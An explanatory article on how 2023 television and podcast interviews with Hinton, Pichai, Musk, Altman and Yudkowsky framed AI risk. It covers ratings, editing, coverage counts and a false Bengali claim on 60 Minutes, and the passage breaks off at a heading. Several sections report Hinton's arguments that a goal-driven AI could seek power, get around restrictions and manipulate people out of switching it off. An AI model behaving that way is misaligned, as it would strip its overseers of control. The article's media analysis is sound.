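# How television and podcast interviews shaped public understanding of AI risk in 2023

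## What was broadcast about AI risk in 2023, and how much of it was there?

In 2023 the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of television news and long podcast interviews. Specialists had argued about them for years, mostly among themselves. The change followed the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022 and drew over a million users within days. By spring, broadcasters were interviewing people who had built such systems, some of whom were warning about them. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, left Google at the start of May and gave a series of interviews. Executives of companies that build leading AI models also gave interviews, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google.

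Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Neither has ever happened, so an interview about existential risk rests on argument and the speaker's standing. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as a hiring tool that marks down one group of applicants, a cloned voice used to defraud a pensioner, false information, job loss, and surveillance. Hinton talked about both in the same interview, so the labels are more useful for classifying claims than people.

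Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, which shapes what problem the audience sees. A reporter can present the same chatbot as a threat to office work, a politically slanted product or an early step towards machines that nobody controls, and each version suggests a different remedy. Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of coverage on which issues the public thinks important. It can work even on a viewer who disbelieves every warning but notices that the subject keeps coming up. Researchers study the media side of both through content analysis, the systematic coding and counting of media content. In a fuller analysis, coders record who speaks and which harms come up in each item, while a simpler one counts how often a word occurs. The television figures for 2023 are word counts, so they support only limited conclusions.

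### Three kinds of interview

An edited segment is a recorded television report in which the reporter's narration joins clips cut from interviews. *60 Minutes*, the weekly newsmagazine of the American network CBS, uses this format. In the transcript of its April report on Google, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley paraphrases Pichai's view of the technology before Pichai speaks.

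A live interview is a short, largely unedited exchange between a presenter and a guest on a news programme. PBS lists Hinton's interview with Geoff Bennett on the *PBS NewsHour*, the American public broadcaster's evening news, at 8 minutes 26 seconds. "Live" is a loose term, because some of these interviews are recorded before broadcast. Four days after the Bennett interview, Christiane Amanpour introduced Hinton on her programme and then played a recording of her colleague Hari Sreenivasan interviewing him, according to the transcript of PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023).

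A long-form interview is a conversation of about one to four hours, usually a podcast, published with little cutting. In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, Fridman (2023) talked for 3 hours 22 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky for about four hours in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why AI Will Kill Us, Aligning LLMs, Nature of Intelligence*. In his notes to the episode, Patel tells listeners in a hurry to skip to the central dispute, which lasts 69 minutes, longer than an ordinary edition of *60 Minutes*.

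One conversation can exist in more than one of these forms. ABC News published Altman's March interview with its correspondent Rebecca Jarvis as an article, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023); as a video of 21 minutes 21 seconds, *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society* (2023); and as a cut of 4 minutes 36 seconds, *OpenAI CEO says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). Brook Silva-Braga of *CBS Saturday Morning* interviewed Hinton in Toronto on 1 March, according to the network's description as reposted by Lifeboat Foundation (2023). CBS (2023) gives the air date as 25 March, and the recording that the network put online runs past 25 minutes, so people who say they saw the Hinton interview may have seen quite different things.

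### The year's main interviews

*60 Minutes* had by far the largest measured audience. It averaged close to nine million viewers a week in the 2022–23 season, and its stories drew a further 15 million views a week online (Fortune, 2023). The 16 April edition, which included a double-length segment on Google, averaged 7.376 million viewers, according to Nielsen figures in *CBS, '60 Minutes' again get most weekly television viewership* (Herbert, 2023). No other prime-time programme passed seven million that week. The 8 October edition, which included Pelley's interview with Hinton, drew about 9.7 million. CBS showed an updated version the following year, according to the introduction to *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (CBS News, 2023).

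Nielsen's averages cover whole editions, so they don't show how many people watched the AI reports. The edition with the Google report also included an interview with the author David Grann, and the one with the Hinton report also featured a general, a sports agent and a company that prints houses.

The same caution applies to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whose interview with Tucker Carlson aired over two evenings on Fox News. Fox News (2023) billed AI as one subject alongside Twitter, Tesla and a rocket launch. The second evening averaged 3.223 million viewers, the most for any Fox News prime-time programme that week, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tucker Carlson's final episodes trailed only NBA playoff games in cable TV* (2023). In the same figures, CNN averaged fewer than a million viewers in prime time, which is a rough guide to the audience for Hinton's appearance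 there in a different week. Podcasts have no equivalent of Nielsen's television ratings, and a download or online view may represent three hours of listening or a few seconds.

Hinton's departure from Google produced the densest cluster of interviews. On 2 May he spoke to the BBC (Taylor, 2023) and to CNN's Jake Tapper (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*). Both PBS interviews followed within a week. Yudkowsky's interviews had begun earlier, on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless*, in an episode dated from an online index, Huberman Lab's *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). At the end of May, a lab executive appeared on the Sunday political programme *Face the Nation*, which is in CBS's own list of its broadcasts that month, *Public Affairs Broadcasts* (2023).

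Three public events about AI risk took place in the same year as the interviews. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Altman both signed it. In November, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

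| Date (2023) | Programme or event | Guest | Length | Audience | Source for date or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | *Bankless* (podcast) | Eliezer Yudkowsky | — | — | Huberman Lab |
| 16–17 March | ABC News | Sam Altman | 4 min 36 s; longer version 21 min 21 s | — | ABC News |
| 22 March | Open letter calling for a pause | | | | |
| 25 March | *CBS Saturday Morning* | Geoffrey Hinton | over 25 min online | — | CBS |
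| 25 March | *Lex Fridman Podcast* | Sam Altman | over 2 h | — | — |
| 30 March | *Lex Fridman Podcast* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 3 h 22 min | — | Fridman |
| 6 April | *Dwarkesh Podcast* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | about 4 h | — | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| 16 April | *60 Minutes*, CBS | Sundar Pichai and other Google leaders | double-length segment | 7.38 million | Herbert |
| 17 and 18 April | *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, Fox News | Elon Musk | two evenings | 3.22 million (18 April) | Fox News |
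| 2 May | BBC | Geoffrey Hinton | — | — | Taylor |
| 2 May | CNN | Geoffrey Hinton | — | — | Korn |
| 5 May | *PBS NewsHour* | Geoffrey Hinton | 8 min 26 s | — | PBS |
| 9 May | *Amanpour and Company*, PBS | Geoffrey Hinton | — | — | PBS |
| 28 May | *Face the Nation*, CBS | Brad Smith, president of Microsoft | — | — | CBS |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction risk | | | | |
| 8 October | *60 Minutes*, CBS | Geoffrey Hinton | 13 min | 9.7 million | CBS's *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023) |
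| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | | | | |

### How much television there was

The big interviews appeared alongside steady ordinary news coverage. *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, by the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, found that online mentions of ChatGPT began on the day of its launch and started a sustained climb on 4 January 2023, with online searches following nearly the same curve. Television followed in early 2023, when stations began to run chatbot stories nearly every day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. That article reports a study of the first six months by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University.

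The Tow Center found most of the television coverage on business channels, with CNBC well ahead. Among the general cable news channels, which carried less, CNN and Fox News mentioned ChatGPT more than MSNBC did. CNN and Fox both reported on education, the workplace and jobs. Fox also focused on political bias, with one host calling ChatGPT a "woke superweapon", and often covered Musk, who had criticised the chatbot in similar terms and later urged a six-month halt to development. According to the same article, about half the voters in an April Fox News poll said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT. Despite the daily coverage, this is less surprising given that the heaviest coverage was on channels for people who follow the stock market.

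The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, records American broadcasts and keeps their captions, which anyone can search through GDELT. GDELT's search tool divides each broadcast into fifteen-second blocks and counts the blocks whose captions include "ChatGPT". This count works reasonably well for comparing how often people said the word on different channels or in different months.

The number of caption blocks that mention ChatGPT is a poor measure of how much coverage AI risk received. A mention counts the same whether the presenter marvels at ChatGPT, mocks it or fears it, and whether the speaker is a lab executive or a critic of the labs. A ten-minute conversation about machines escaping human control adds nothing to the count if neither speaker names ChatGPT, while a market report adds a block each time it mentions the product in passing. Live captions also contain errors,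 and the search may miss the name if a captioner types it as two words.

Audience size is also missing, which is a large gap. The Tow Center compared business and cable news channels, which excludes CBS, ABC and PBS. Its comparison therefore leaves out the Google and Hinton reports on *60 Minutes*, Altman's ABC interview and both of Hinton's PBS interviews. The channel rankings omit the broadcasts that reached the most people, as well as all podcasts.

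Later GDELT counts show that television interest in ChatGPT was narrow. In the GDELT Project's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels*, mainstream channels mention ChatGPT little while business channels continue to cover it, and one CNBC programme, *Squawk on the Street*, accounts for 11.6% of all mentions across six channels. The programme covers the opening of the American stock market for about two hours each weekday, which is roughly 1% of the six channels' round-the-clock output, so its share of mentions is about ten times its share of airtime. Many of the mentions in a caption count probably come from discussion of share prices and corporate strategy.

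The Tow Center's article quoted Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, who said such coverage usually begins with inflated promises, then splits between utopia and apocalypse, and calms down after a few months. According to the article, a cooling-off seemed unlikely for chatbots. But coverage did cool, at least on television, where OpenAI had largely dropped out of the news by 13 April 2024, according to the GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024). The post tracks only that company's name, so presenters may have moved on to other companies or simply to "AI".

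CBS's list of its own broadcasts allows a cruder check that does not depend on a product name. In May 2023, the month Hinton left Google and Altman testified to the US Senate, *Face the Nation* aired four times, and AI came up in one edition, on 28 May. Smith discussed the technology's benefits and risks, deepfakes in the coming presidential election and a new federal agency to oversee AI. Christopher Krebs, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, also spoke about regulation. The other three editions were largely about the debt ceiling, the southern border, abortion and a mass shooting in Texas. *60 Minutes* ran nine new reports in the same month. One involved AI, and it was about criminals who use the technology to cheat elderly people. Between mid-September and Christmas the programme broadcast about 45 more reports, and only the Hinton interview was about AI.

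## How did television turn an expert's view into a short message?

Geoffrey Hinton gave American television at least five interviews between March and October 2023: two to CBS, one to CNN and two to PBS. Because the speaker and subject stay the same while the length, editing and interviewer change, the interviews are useful for comparing how each format presents an expert's view. But Hinton was also changing his mind that spring. He told PBS on 9 May that he had become convinced only "a couple months ago" that digital systems learn by a better method than the brain does. Brook Silva-Braga of CBS had interviewed him on 1 March, so some of the difference between the March and May interviews probably comes from the change in Hinton's views.

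### "Not inconceivable"

Silva-Braga asked Hinton about human extinction late in a long conversation, almost 28 minutes into the recording CBS put online. The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023) transcribes the passage. Its author had seen people sharing news articles about the remark that often left out the context.

The lead-up takes less than two minutes. Silva-Braga asked whether AI might take off before people were ready, and Hinton said that this concerned him "a bit". Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now he thought it might take 20 years or less, and he would not completely rule out five. Silva-Braga then asked whether he shared the concern that a system much smarter than people could be massively dangerous. Hinton again said "a bit" before turning to politics. He was not confident that President Putin would use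 AI in ways that help people, and he thought Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons right away if he had them.

Silva-Braga then offered "the most pointed version of the question" and told Hinton that he could laugh it off or not answer. He asked what the chances were of AI wiping out humanity, and whether they could put a number on it. Hinton said it was somewhere between nothing and 100 percent, and laughed. "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He added that if people are sensible, they will try to develop AI so that it doesn't wipe them out, but that the political system worried him because it needs everybody to be sensible.

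In context, Hinton declines to give a probability and attributes most of his worry to politics. Quoted alone, "not inconceivable" leaves out the politics and doesn't sound like a refusal to give a probability. The phrase literally means only that the chance is above zero, but a reader who sees it in a headline with the name of a founder of the field will take it as a warning. The post's author concluded that Hinton seemed more concerned about bad actors than about well-meaning developers losing control, and could not tell whether he put the chance of extinction above 1% or above 10%.

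CBS News summarized its broadcast piece, *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" talks impact and potential of new AI*, as covering the past, present and future of the technology. It did not use extinction to promote the interview. Writers elsewhere created the short version that people shared by taking two words from the 28th minute. Publishing a full recording is supposed to protect a speaker from being quoted out of context, but it also gives people more to quote.

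### Three interviews in eight days

On 2 May, the day after news of his departure from Google broke, Hinton told Jake Tapper of CNN that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" and say that people should worry about machines getting control over them. The headline on Korn's report for the network omitted "sort of" but accurately described him as blowing the whistle on the technology. However, the phrase usually describes an employee who exposes an employer, and Hinton spent part of the following week correcting that impression. He told PBS that everybody wanted to spin the story as though he had left because Google was doing bad things, and that this was "more or less the opposite of the truth".

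Hinton briefly told Tapper why he was worried. He said that a much smarter system would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned that from people, that it could program and so would find ways around restrictions, and that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He also said he had no remedy to offer. Korn took the present harms from other interviews. Lost jobs and the difficulty of knowing what is true came from Hinton's interview with the *New York Times*, and misinformation came from an appearance on CNN the same day by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

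Three days later Geoff Bennett interviewed Hinton on the *PBS NewsHour* for under nine minutes. In the transcript published by Bennett and Cuevas, Bennett asks what the risks are, and Hinton lists fake news, polarisation by sites that get people to click on things that make them indignant, and unemployment while the gains go to the rich. He mentions bias and discrimination as risks that other people discuss, then says he wants to talk about a different risk, that of superintelligent AI taking control from people.

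Bennett asked why an AI would want to do that, and Hinton's answer was the clearest argument in any of the five interviews. He described giving an AI a goal and the ability to create subgoals, much as someone who wants to reach the airport makes a subgoal of getting a taxi. The AI will soon notice that getting more control makes almost every other goal easier to reach, so even a reasonable goal could lead it to seek power. Hinton added that because it has read every novel and Machiavelli too, it might manipulate people into handing over that power without their noticing. Researchers call this argument instrumental convergence. It doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious, and Hinton had dismissed Bennett's suggestion that it would need some form of sentience.

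Bennett also raised the main criticism, made by other experts, that this dystopian future distracts from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Hinton replied that he didn't want to distract from those problems and that people should work on them too, but he was adding another. He chose it partly because he thought governments might cooperate against a machine takeover, as they had done to reduce the chance of nuclear war. A takeover threatens the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike.

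The interview PBS broadcast on 9 May lasted about 18 minutes. Christiane Amanpour introduced it by saying that the threat might be even more urgent than climate change, "if you can imagine that". Hinton used the extra time partly to explain why he had changed his mind. He said that ten thousand copies of one model can run on different machines, each learning from different data, and then share what they have learned by copying their connection strengths. He put the rate at trillions of bits a second, compared with the hundreds that people pass on in sentences.

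He also had time to discuss policy. He wanted governments to treat unlabelled AI-made video like counterfeit money and jail its makers for ten years, though he added that some politicians would quite like to lose democracy. He thought researchers inside the companies would have to work out how to control superintelligence through many small experiments. He estimated that 99 percent of the money was going into developing AI and 1 percent into addressing its dangers, and thought the split should be more like 50–50.

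The interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, twice turned to present harms, asking first about white-collar jobs and later about governments and fake video. Both times Hinton answered and then returned to the risk of AI taking over. The second time, he said, "But that's not the main thing I'm talking about." In this public television interview, at least, the emphasis on existential risk came from Hinton.

Geoffrey Hinton gave different reasons on CNN and PBS for not signing the March letter that called for a six-month pause. He told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. On PBS he said that a pause wasn't feasible because the technology would be so useful for medicine, solar cells and flood prediction, though the letter may have been a sensible way to get media attention. The two reasons are compatible, but viewers who saw only one of the interviews would have come away with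 only one of them.

### Inside the *60 Minutes* segment

Scott Pelley's report on Hinton, broadcast on 8 October, ran for 13 minutes 12 seconds. The transcript on the CBS News website is of the updated version shown on 16 June 2024, so its wording may differ from the original. Its first nine minutes match the subtitles of the October broadcast, 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, apart from updates such as Hinton's age. The questions and answers in the closing minutes match those from the 2023 transcript, which Downes reproduces in a blog post, *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* The post leaves out most of Pelley's narration.

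| Time | What the viewer sees and hears |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:48 | Pelley's introduction: AI may save the world or end it, and machines could take over |
| 0:48–1:40 | Quick questions on whether AI understands, is intelligent and will be conscious |
| 1:40–2:59 | Hinton's early career and the Turing Award, computing's highest prize |
| 2:59–4:13 | Football-playing robots, and how a neural network learns |
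| 4:13–5:23 | How much chatbots know, and why nobody fully understands them |
| 5:23–6:12 | How AI might escape control |
| 6:12–7:37 | Hinton's ancestors and father |
| 7:37–8:21 | Google's chatbot Bard writes a story |
| 8:21–9:25 | Whether chatbots are "just" autocomplete; Hinton types a riddle |
| 9:25–13:12 | The riddle's answer, medicine, jobs, other harms, safety, takeover, closing thoughts |

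Pelley brings up AI takeover before Hinton speaks. On the *NewsHour*, Hinton had raised it himself, after going through the other risks. The exchange after Pelley's introduction is fast, and several of his questions are statements for Hinton to confirm: "You believe they can understand?" "Yes." "You believe they are intelligent?" "Yes." Within a minute, viewers have heard that people will be the second most intelligent beings on the planet. These are the most disputed answers in the segment and also the shortest. The passage about Hinton's father, an authority on beetles, is longer than the one about machines escaping control.

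In the ninth minute, Hinton argues that chatbots do more than predict the next word, because predicting it really accurately takes understanding. Pelley then says in narration, "To prove it", and Hinton types a riddle into GPT-4. He asks how to have every room white in two years if some are now white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. GPT-4 tells him to repaint only the blue rooms and warns that painting the yellow ones would waste resources. Hinton is delighted because he hadn't thought of that.

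One good answer shows that a system can solve one riddle, but not how often it fails on others or whether it understands, so "prove" is too strong a word. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of chatbots, made this complaint in a column in which he wrote himself into the transcript as an extra panellist. He called the demonstration confirmation bias, listed errors that chatbots were making at the time, such as judging two pounds of feathers lighter than one pound of bricks, and wished the interview had "acknowledged that there is another side to the argument". Downes, who mostly sides with Hinton, answers the column line by line. He replies that people make mistakes too, and that it is remarkable that the machines get anything right.

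Marcus is right that the other side is missing. CBS shows only Pelley and Hinton discussing the questions. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and publicly dismissed fears of an AI takeover, appears only when Pelley mentions the prize and identifies him as the man "on the left".

The editing also misled Marcus himself. In October, CBS reused a scene from its April report in which Bard completes the six-word story about baby shoes. In April, Pelley had called it a famous story often attributed to Hemingway. CBS cut that clause to save a few seconds, so in October he said only that they had asked Bard "to write a story from six words". Marcus took the six words for Bard's own work and accused the programme of not checking whether they were original. Downes points out that they were the prompt.

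Near the end Pelley asks, "The risks are what?" Hinton answers on camera, in about thirty words, that a whole class of people may be unemployed and not much valued. Pelley then covers fake news, unintended bias in employment and policing, and autonomous battlefield robots in one sentence of narration. That sentence comes from the 2024 text, though Fortune (2023) reported two days after the original broadcast that Hinton had called on governments not to build battlefield robots. Pelley then asks four questions about AI takeover, and Hinton answers in about ninety words. He says he can't see a path that guarantees safety, that people normally get a totally novel thing wrong the first time, and that they must not get AI systems wrong "because they might take over".

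Hinton had used this order of priority himself in May, so CBS didn't invent it. But the segment told viewers that machines might want power without his explanation of why. Pelley asked, "Why would they want to?", almost word for word what Bennett had asked on PBS. Hinton answered Bennett with the taxi example and subgoals. In the CBS segment, he says that he isn't predicting it will happen, that it would be great to stop machines ever wanting to, and that it isn't clear anyone can. It isn't publicly known whether he also gave Pelley the longer explanation and the producers cut it.

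Hinton ends the segment by talking about uncertainty, which he calls his main message, but headline writers chose other points. CBS titled its video with the claim that AI "might take over" one day "if it isn't developed responsibly". That condition is more reassuring than anything Hinton says in the closing exchange, where he can't promise safety on any path. The University of Toronto, where he is a professor emeritus, took "turning point" for the U of T News headline *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023). Fortune reported that his biggest immediate worry was the labour market. Each version has a basis in the same thirteen minutes, but three people who each read a different one would have disagreed about what he had warned of.

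### What the editing was good for

Even so, no other version of Hinton's argument is known to have reached as many people at once as the October segment, and most viewers were presumably not looking for it. Pelley also asks, as an ordinary viewer would, why people couldn't just turn the systems off if they became malevolent. Hinton's reply, that the systems will be good at talking people out of it, makes the control problem understandable without a technical background.

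Pelley also uses the robots to explain how software learns. In about forty seconds of narration, he says that it learns in layers, that when a robot scores, a message goes back through them confirming the pathway, and that correct connections grow stronger while wrong ones weaken. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot learns mainly by predicting text rather than playing games, but the central idea is right, and few viewers would have sat through a fuller version. The broadcast also included Hinton's hedges, "That's a possibility" and "I'm not saying it will happen."

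Marcus's annotations are the best evidence of the segment's accuracy, because he had every motive to find fault. He objects repeatedly to Hinton's claims about intelligence and understanding, but mostly agrees about the risks. He accepts that nobody fully understands how the networks work, that letting them write and run code is a serious worry, that they could manipulate people, and that no known path guarantees safety. He worries more about people misusing AI than about AI taking over, but says a takeover can't be fully ruled out. So the segment is weakest as a guide to what chatbots could do in 2023, and considerably better as a summary of what worried people who knew the field.

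### How a claim about Bengali reached the air

The April report on Google had used the same methods, and it broadcast a false statement to more than seven million viewers. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the passage begins about twelve minutes in and lasts a little over a minute. Pelley says some AI systems are teaching themselves skills nobody expected. His example is a Google program that adapted on its own after a prompt in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, says that with very little prompting in Bengali, the system "can now translate all of Bengali". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then describes an "aspect of this" that people in the field call a "black box".

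Pelley says in his narration that the program had no prior exposure to Bengali. Manyika doesn't say this on air, but his clip comes after the narration, so viewers hear it as confirmation. Pichai's "this" has no clear referent on its own, but after the cut it seems to refer to the Bengali episode.

The program was PaLM, a Google language model, and Google's paper describing it lists Bengali among the languages in its training data. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had previously co-led Google's AI ethics team, posted the evidence the day after the broadcast and wrote that the claim "appears to be a lie" (Mitchell, 2023).

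News outlets disagree about how much Bengali was in PaLM's training data. BuzzFeed News and TweakTown, a technology site, give the paper's figure as 0.026%, while Fox News, reporting Mitchell's thread, gives 0.006%. The Daily Beast reports roughly 194 million tokens, the word fragments in which such models process text. The PaLM paper puts the whole training set at 780 billion tokens, which makes the Bengali share about 0.025%, so 0.026% is the better figure. Though a tiny share, 194 million tokens is enough to fill a few hundred books.

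Google had made a narrower claim, which was true. When Pichai demonstrated PaLM at the company's developer conference in 2022, he said that it had never seen "parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning a sentence and its translation side by side. Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, repeated the point to BuzzFeed News. He said that the company had never claimed that PaLM wasn't trained in Bengali, and that it had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or to answer questions. It is still interesting if a model can translate between Bengali and English after reading a lot of both but no examples of translation. But Pelley's narration said that PaLM was "not trained to know" the language, and a post from the programme's Twitter account went further, saying that it "spoke in a foreign language it was never trained to know".

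Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also objected to Manyika's half of the exchange. She asked what "all of Bengali" could mean and how anyone had tested it, a point that AIwire (2023) also reported. In a post on the segment, she argued that if a company creates ignorance about its training data, "of course system performance will be surprising". Bjarnason (2023) singled out this line in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*. She was just as critical of the next exchange, in which Pelley asks Pichai how Google can turn loose on society something it doesn't fully understand, and Pichai answers that nobody fully understands the human mind either. Bender thought that reporters should recognise this move and push back, because it presents a product as a mysterious being and lets its maker avoid accountability. Pelley then wondered whether Bard's short story had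 come from the same black box.

A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the clip concerned PaLM, not Bard, which clarified the model involved but did not correct the main error. CBS did not respond on the record to BuzzFeed News or return a request from Fox News. The transcript that CBS News published includes an editor's note about staff edits to match the text to the video, but no correction about Bengali.

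Elsewhere in the same report, Manyika asked Bard about inflation, and it recommended five books. Pelley says CBS checked days later and found that none of them existed. CBS did not check the company's own statement before airing it, although the answer was in a public paper. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, blamed the failure on not consulting a credible AI scholar or technology journalist. Everyone who explains the technology in the transcript works for Google. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, describe the appearance as part of a publicity campaign by a normally press-shy company that was worried about ChatGPT. CBS got rare access to Google's laboratories, and a story about a machine that teaches itself languages suited both CBS and Google.

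The error also continued to reach viewers online. By April 2024 the video, 60 Minutes' *The AI revolution* (2023), had about four million views on YouTube.

### A warning and a product launch

Fox News aired Tucker Carlson's interview with Elon Musk over the two evenings after the Google report. Carlson, who largely shared Musk's views, had recorded a long conversation with him on 13 April, and Fox cut it into two parts.

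Musk's warning was as strong as anything Hinton said. He argued that AI is more dangerous than badly managed aircraft design or bad car production because it has "the potential of civilization destruction". He called the probability "non-trivial", however small people think it is. He supported government regulation even though it is "not fun to be regulated", according to a network report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) reports that in the second part he predicted AI would significantly influence elections and called for some federal oversight.

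In the first part, Musk also announced TruthGPT, a competitor to ChatGPT that he described as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the nature of the universe. He said this "might be the best path to safety" (Inquirer, *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI*, 2023). According to the Indian newspaper Udayavani, he argued that a system curious about people is less likely to wipe them out. This is a substantive claim about how goals affect behaviour, but an obvious difficulty is that people have studied plenty of things and then damaged them. Within one conversation, the audience heard about a danger to civilisation, a complaint that ChatGPT's makers were training it "to be politically correct", and a new product that would solve both problems. Musk had already incorporated a business called X.AI Corp.

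Hinton had told PBS that he left Google so he could speak without considering a company's interests. Musk's commercial interest gives an interviewer something to ask about, though it doesn't make his warning false, and he had been giving similar warnings before he had a chatbot to sell. The Associated Press connected his warning to his business plans in a report that Fortune published as *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023), under a headline that also places the launch just weeks after his call for a halt to AI development. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* presents the plan and the "dire warning" together, and describes ChatGPT as the work of "progressive programmers".

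Pelley asked Hinton, as a sceptic might, why people couldn't just switch AI off. Carlson instead asked Musk whether it was really conceivable that AI could take control, reach a point where nobody could turn it off, and make decisions for people. "Yeah, absolutely," Musk said. He was agreeing that this was conceivable, which is close to Hinton's "not inconceivable". The Daily Caller News Foundation, which Carlson co-founded, published the clip as *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could 'Absolutely' Take Control Of Civilization*, attaching Musk's "absolutely" to the taking of control.

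### How often cable guests and hosts disagree

Carlson's rapport with Musk fits a longer trend on American cable news. *Disagreement Is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) covers 17,000 episodes of 24 programmes on Fox News, CNN and MSNBC between 2010 and 2024. AI is not among its topic categories. The researchers split the transcripts into 2.13 million pairs of host remarks and guest responses, and used a language model to label each pair as agreement, disagreement or neutral. The labels were right 89% of the time on a test set.

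Across the whole collection, 16% of the pairs were disagreement, 30% agreement and the rest neutral. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of disagreement fell by roughly a third on Fox, a quarter on CNN and a fifth on MSNBC. Guests on Carlson's programme contradicted him in about a third of exchanges in 2017 and in about 15% by April 2023, the month he interviewed Musk and the programme ended.

Some of these findings need caution because the researchers had far more complete records for Fox than for the other two channels, and nothing for most programmes between 2014 and 2016. An error rate of 11% is also large for a category that makes up only 16% of the data, though if the errors stayed similar from year to year, they would distort the level more than the decline. A pair counts as disagreement only if the guest explicitly refutes, contradicts or corrects the host, so a hard question that the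 guest answers calmly is likely to count as neutral. Under this rule, "Yeah, absolutely" counts as agreement, but Bennett's challenge to Hinton about distraction, the toughest question in any of the Hinton interviews, would probably not count as disagreement.

The study also leaves out PBS and CBS, where four of Hinton's five interviews appeared. Its findings help describe the setting in which Carlson's viewers heard Musk, and perhaps Tapper's programme, which is in the sample. The transcripts are better evidence for *60 Minutes*, where disagreement was missing because of which other experts CBS chose to put on screen.

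## What did long podcast interviews add, and what did their hosts leave unchallenged?

Podcast hosts had hours to hear from more than one expert and follow the steps of an argument, while a thirteen-minute television report has little room for either. In the last week of March 2023, Lex Fridman, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who hosts one of the world's most popular interview shows, released almost six hours of conversation about advanced AI in two episodes. His guests were Sam Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects such work to kill everyone. Together, the episodes come close to a debate, though neither man could reply to the other.

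### How the format works

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2023) runs 2 hours 28 minutes. The notes to the podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* episode divide it into chapters that range from GPT-4 and consciousness to aliens and love. The longest, at 52 minutes, is "How AGI may kill us", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. That chapter is about four times as long as CBS's entire October report on Hinton.

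Podcast hosts do edit a little. *Bankless* opened its February episode with a clip of Yudkowsky at his bleakest, before the hosts' introduction, much as a television programme previews its best line.

Hosts of these shows often know the field first-hand. Fridman has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. According to *The Idiot* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* profile, his break came in 2019, when a study he had led on Tesla's driver-assistance system caught Elon Musk's attention and won him an interview. He could ask Altman how OpenAI trains its models and follow the answer, whereas Pelley needed football-playing robots to explain learning to viewers. But these hosts often know people in the field too. Fridman told listeners at the start of the interview that he had spoken with many of OpenAI's staff "on and off the mic" and felt honoured to know them.

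Listeners choose a long interview, and those who stay into the third hour presumably want to hear it. Other people come across it through clips. Fridman has a second YouTube channel for them, and the writer who profiled him for CJR discovered him when YouTube recommended a clip about sleep. Fridman's own work had also circulated without its context. He told Altman that a widely shared picture showing GPT-4 as an enormous circle came from a talk he gave around the release of GPT-3. In the talk he compared AI models with the human brain and used "GPT-4" loosely for some future system. Journalists, he said, "just took a snapshot", and the picture was taken as a forecast.

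Recording in advance also meant that interviews could miss recent news. Fridman and Altman talked on 20 March, the Monday after GPT-4 came out, and the episode appeared on the 25th. Neither man could mention the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which came out on the 22nd.

### Altman: release early and learn

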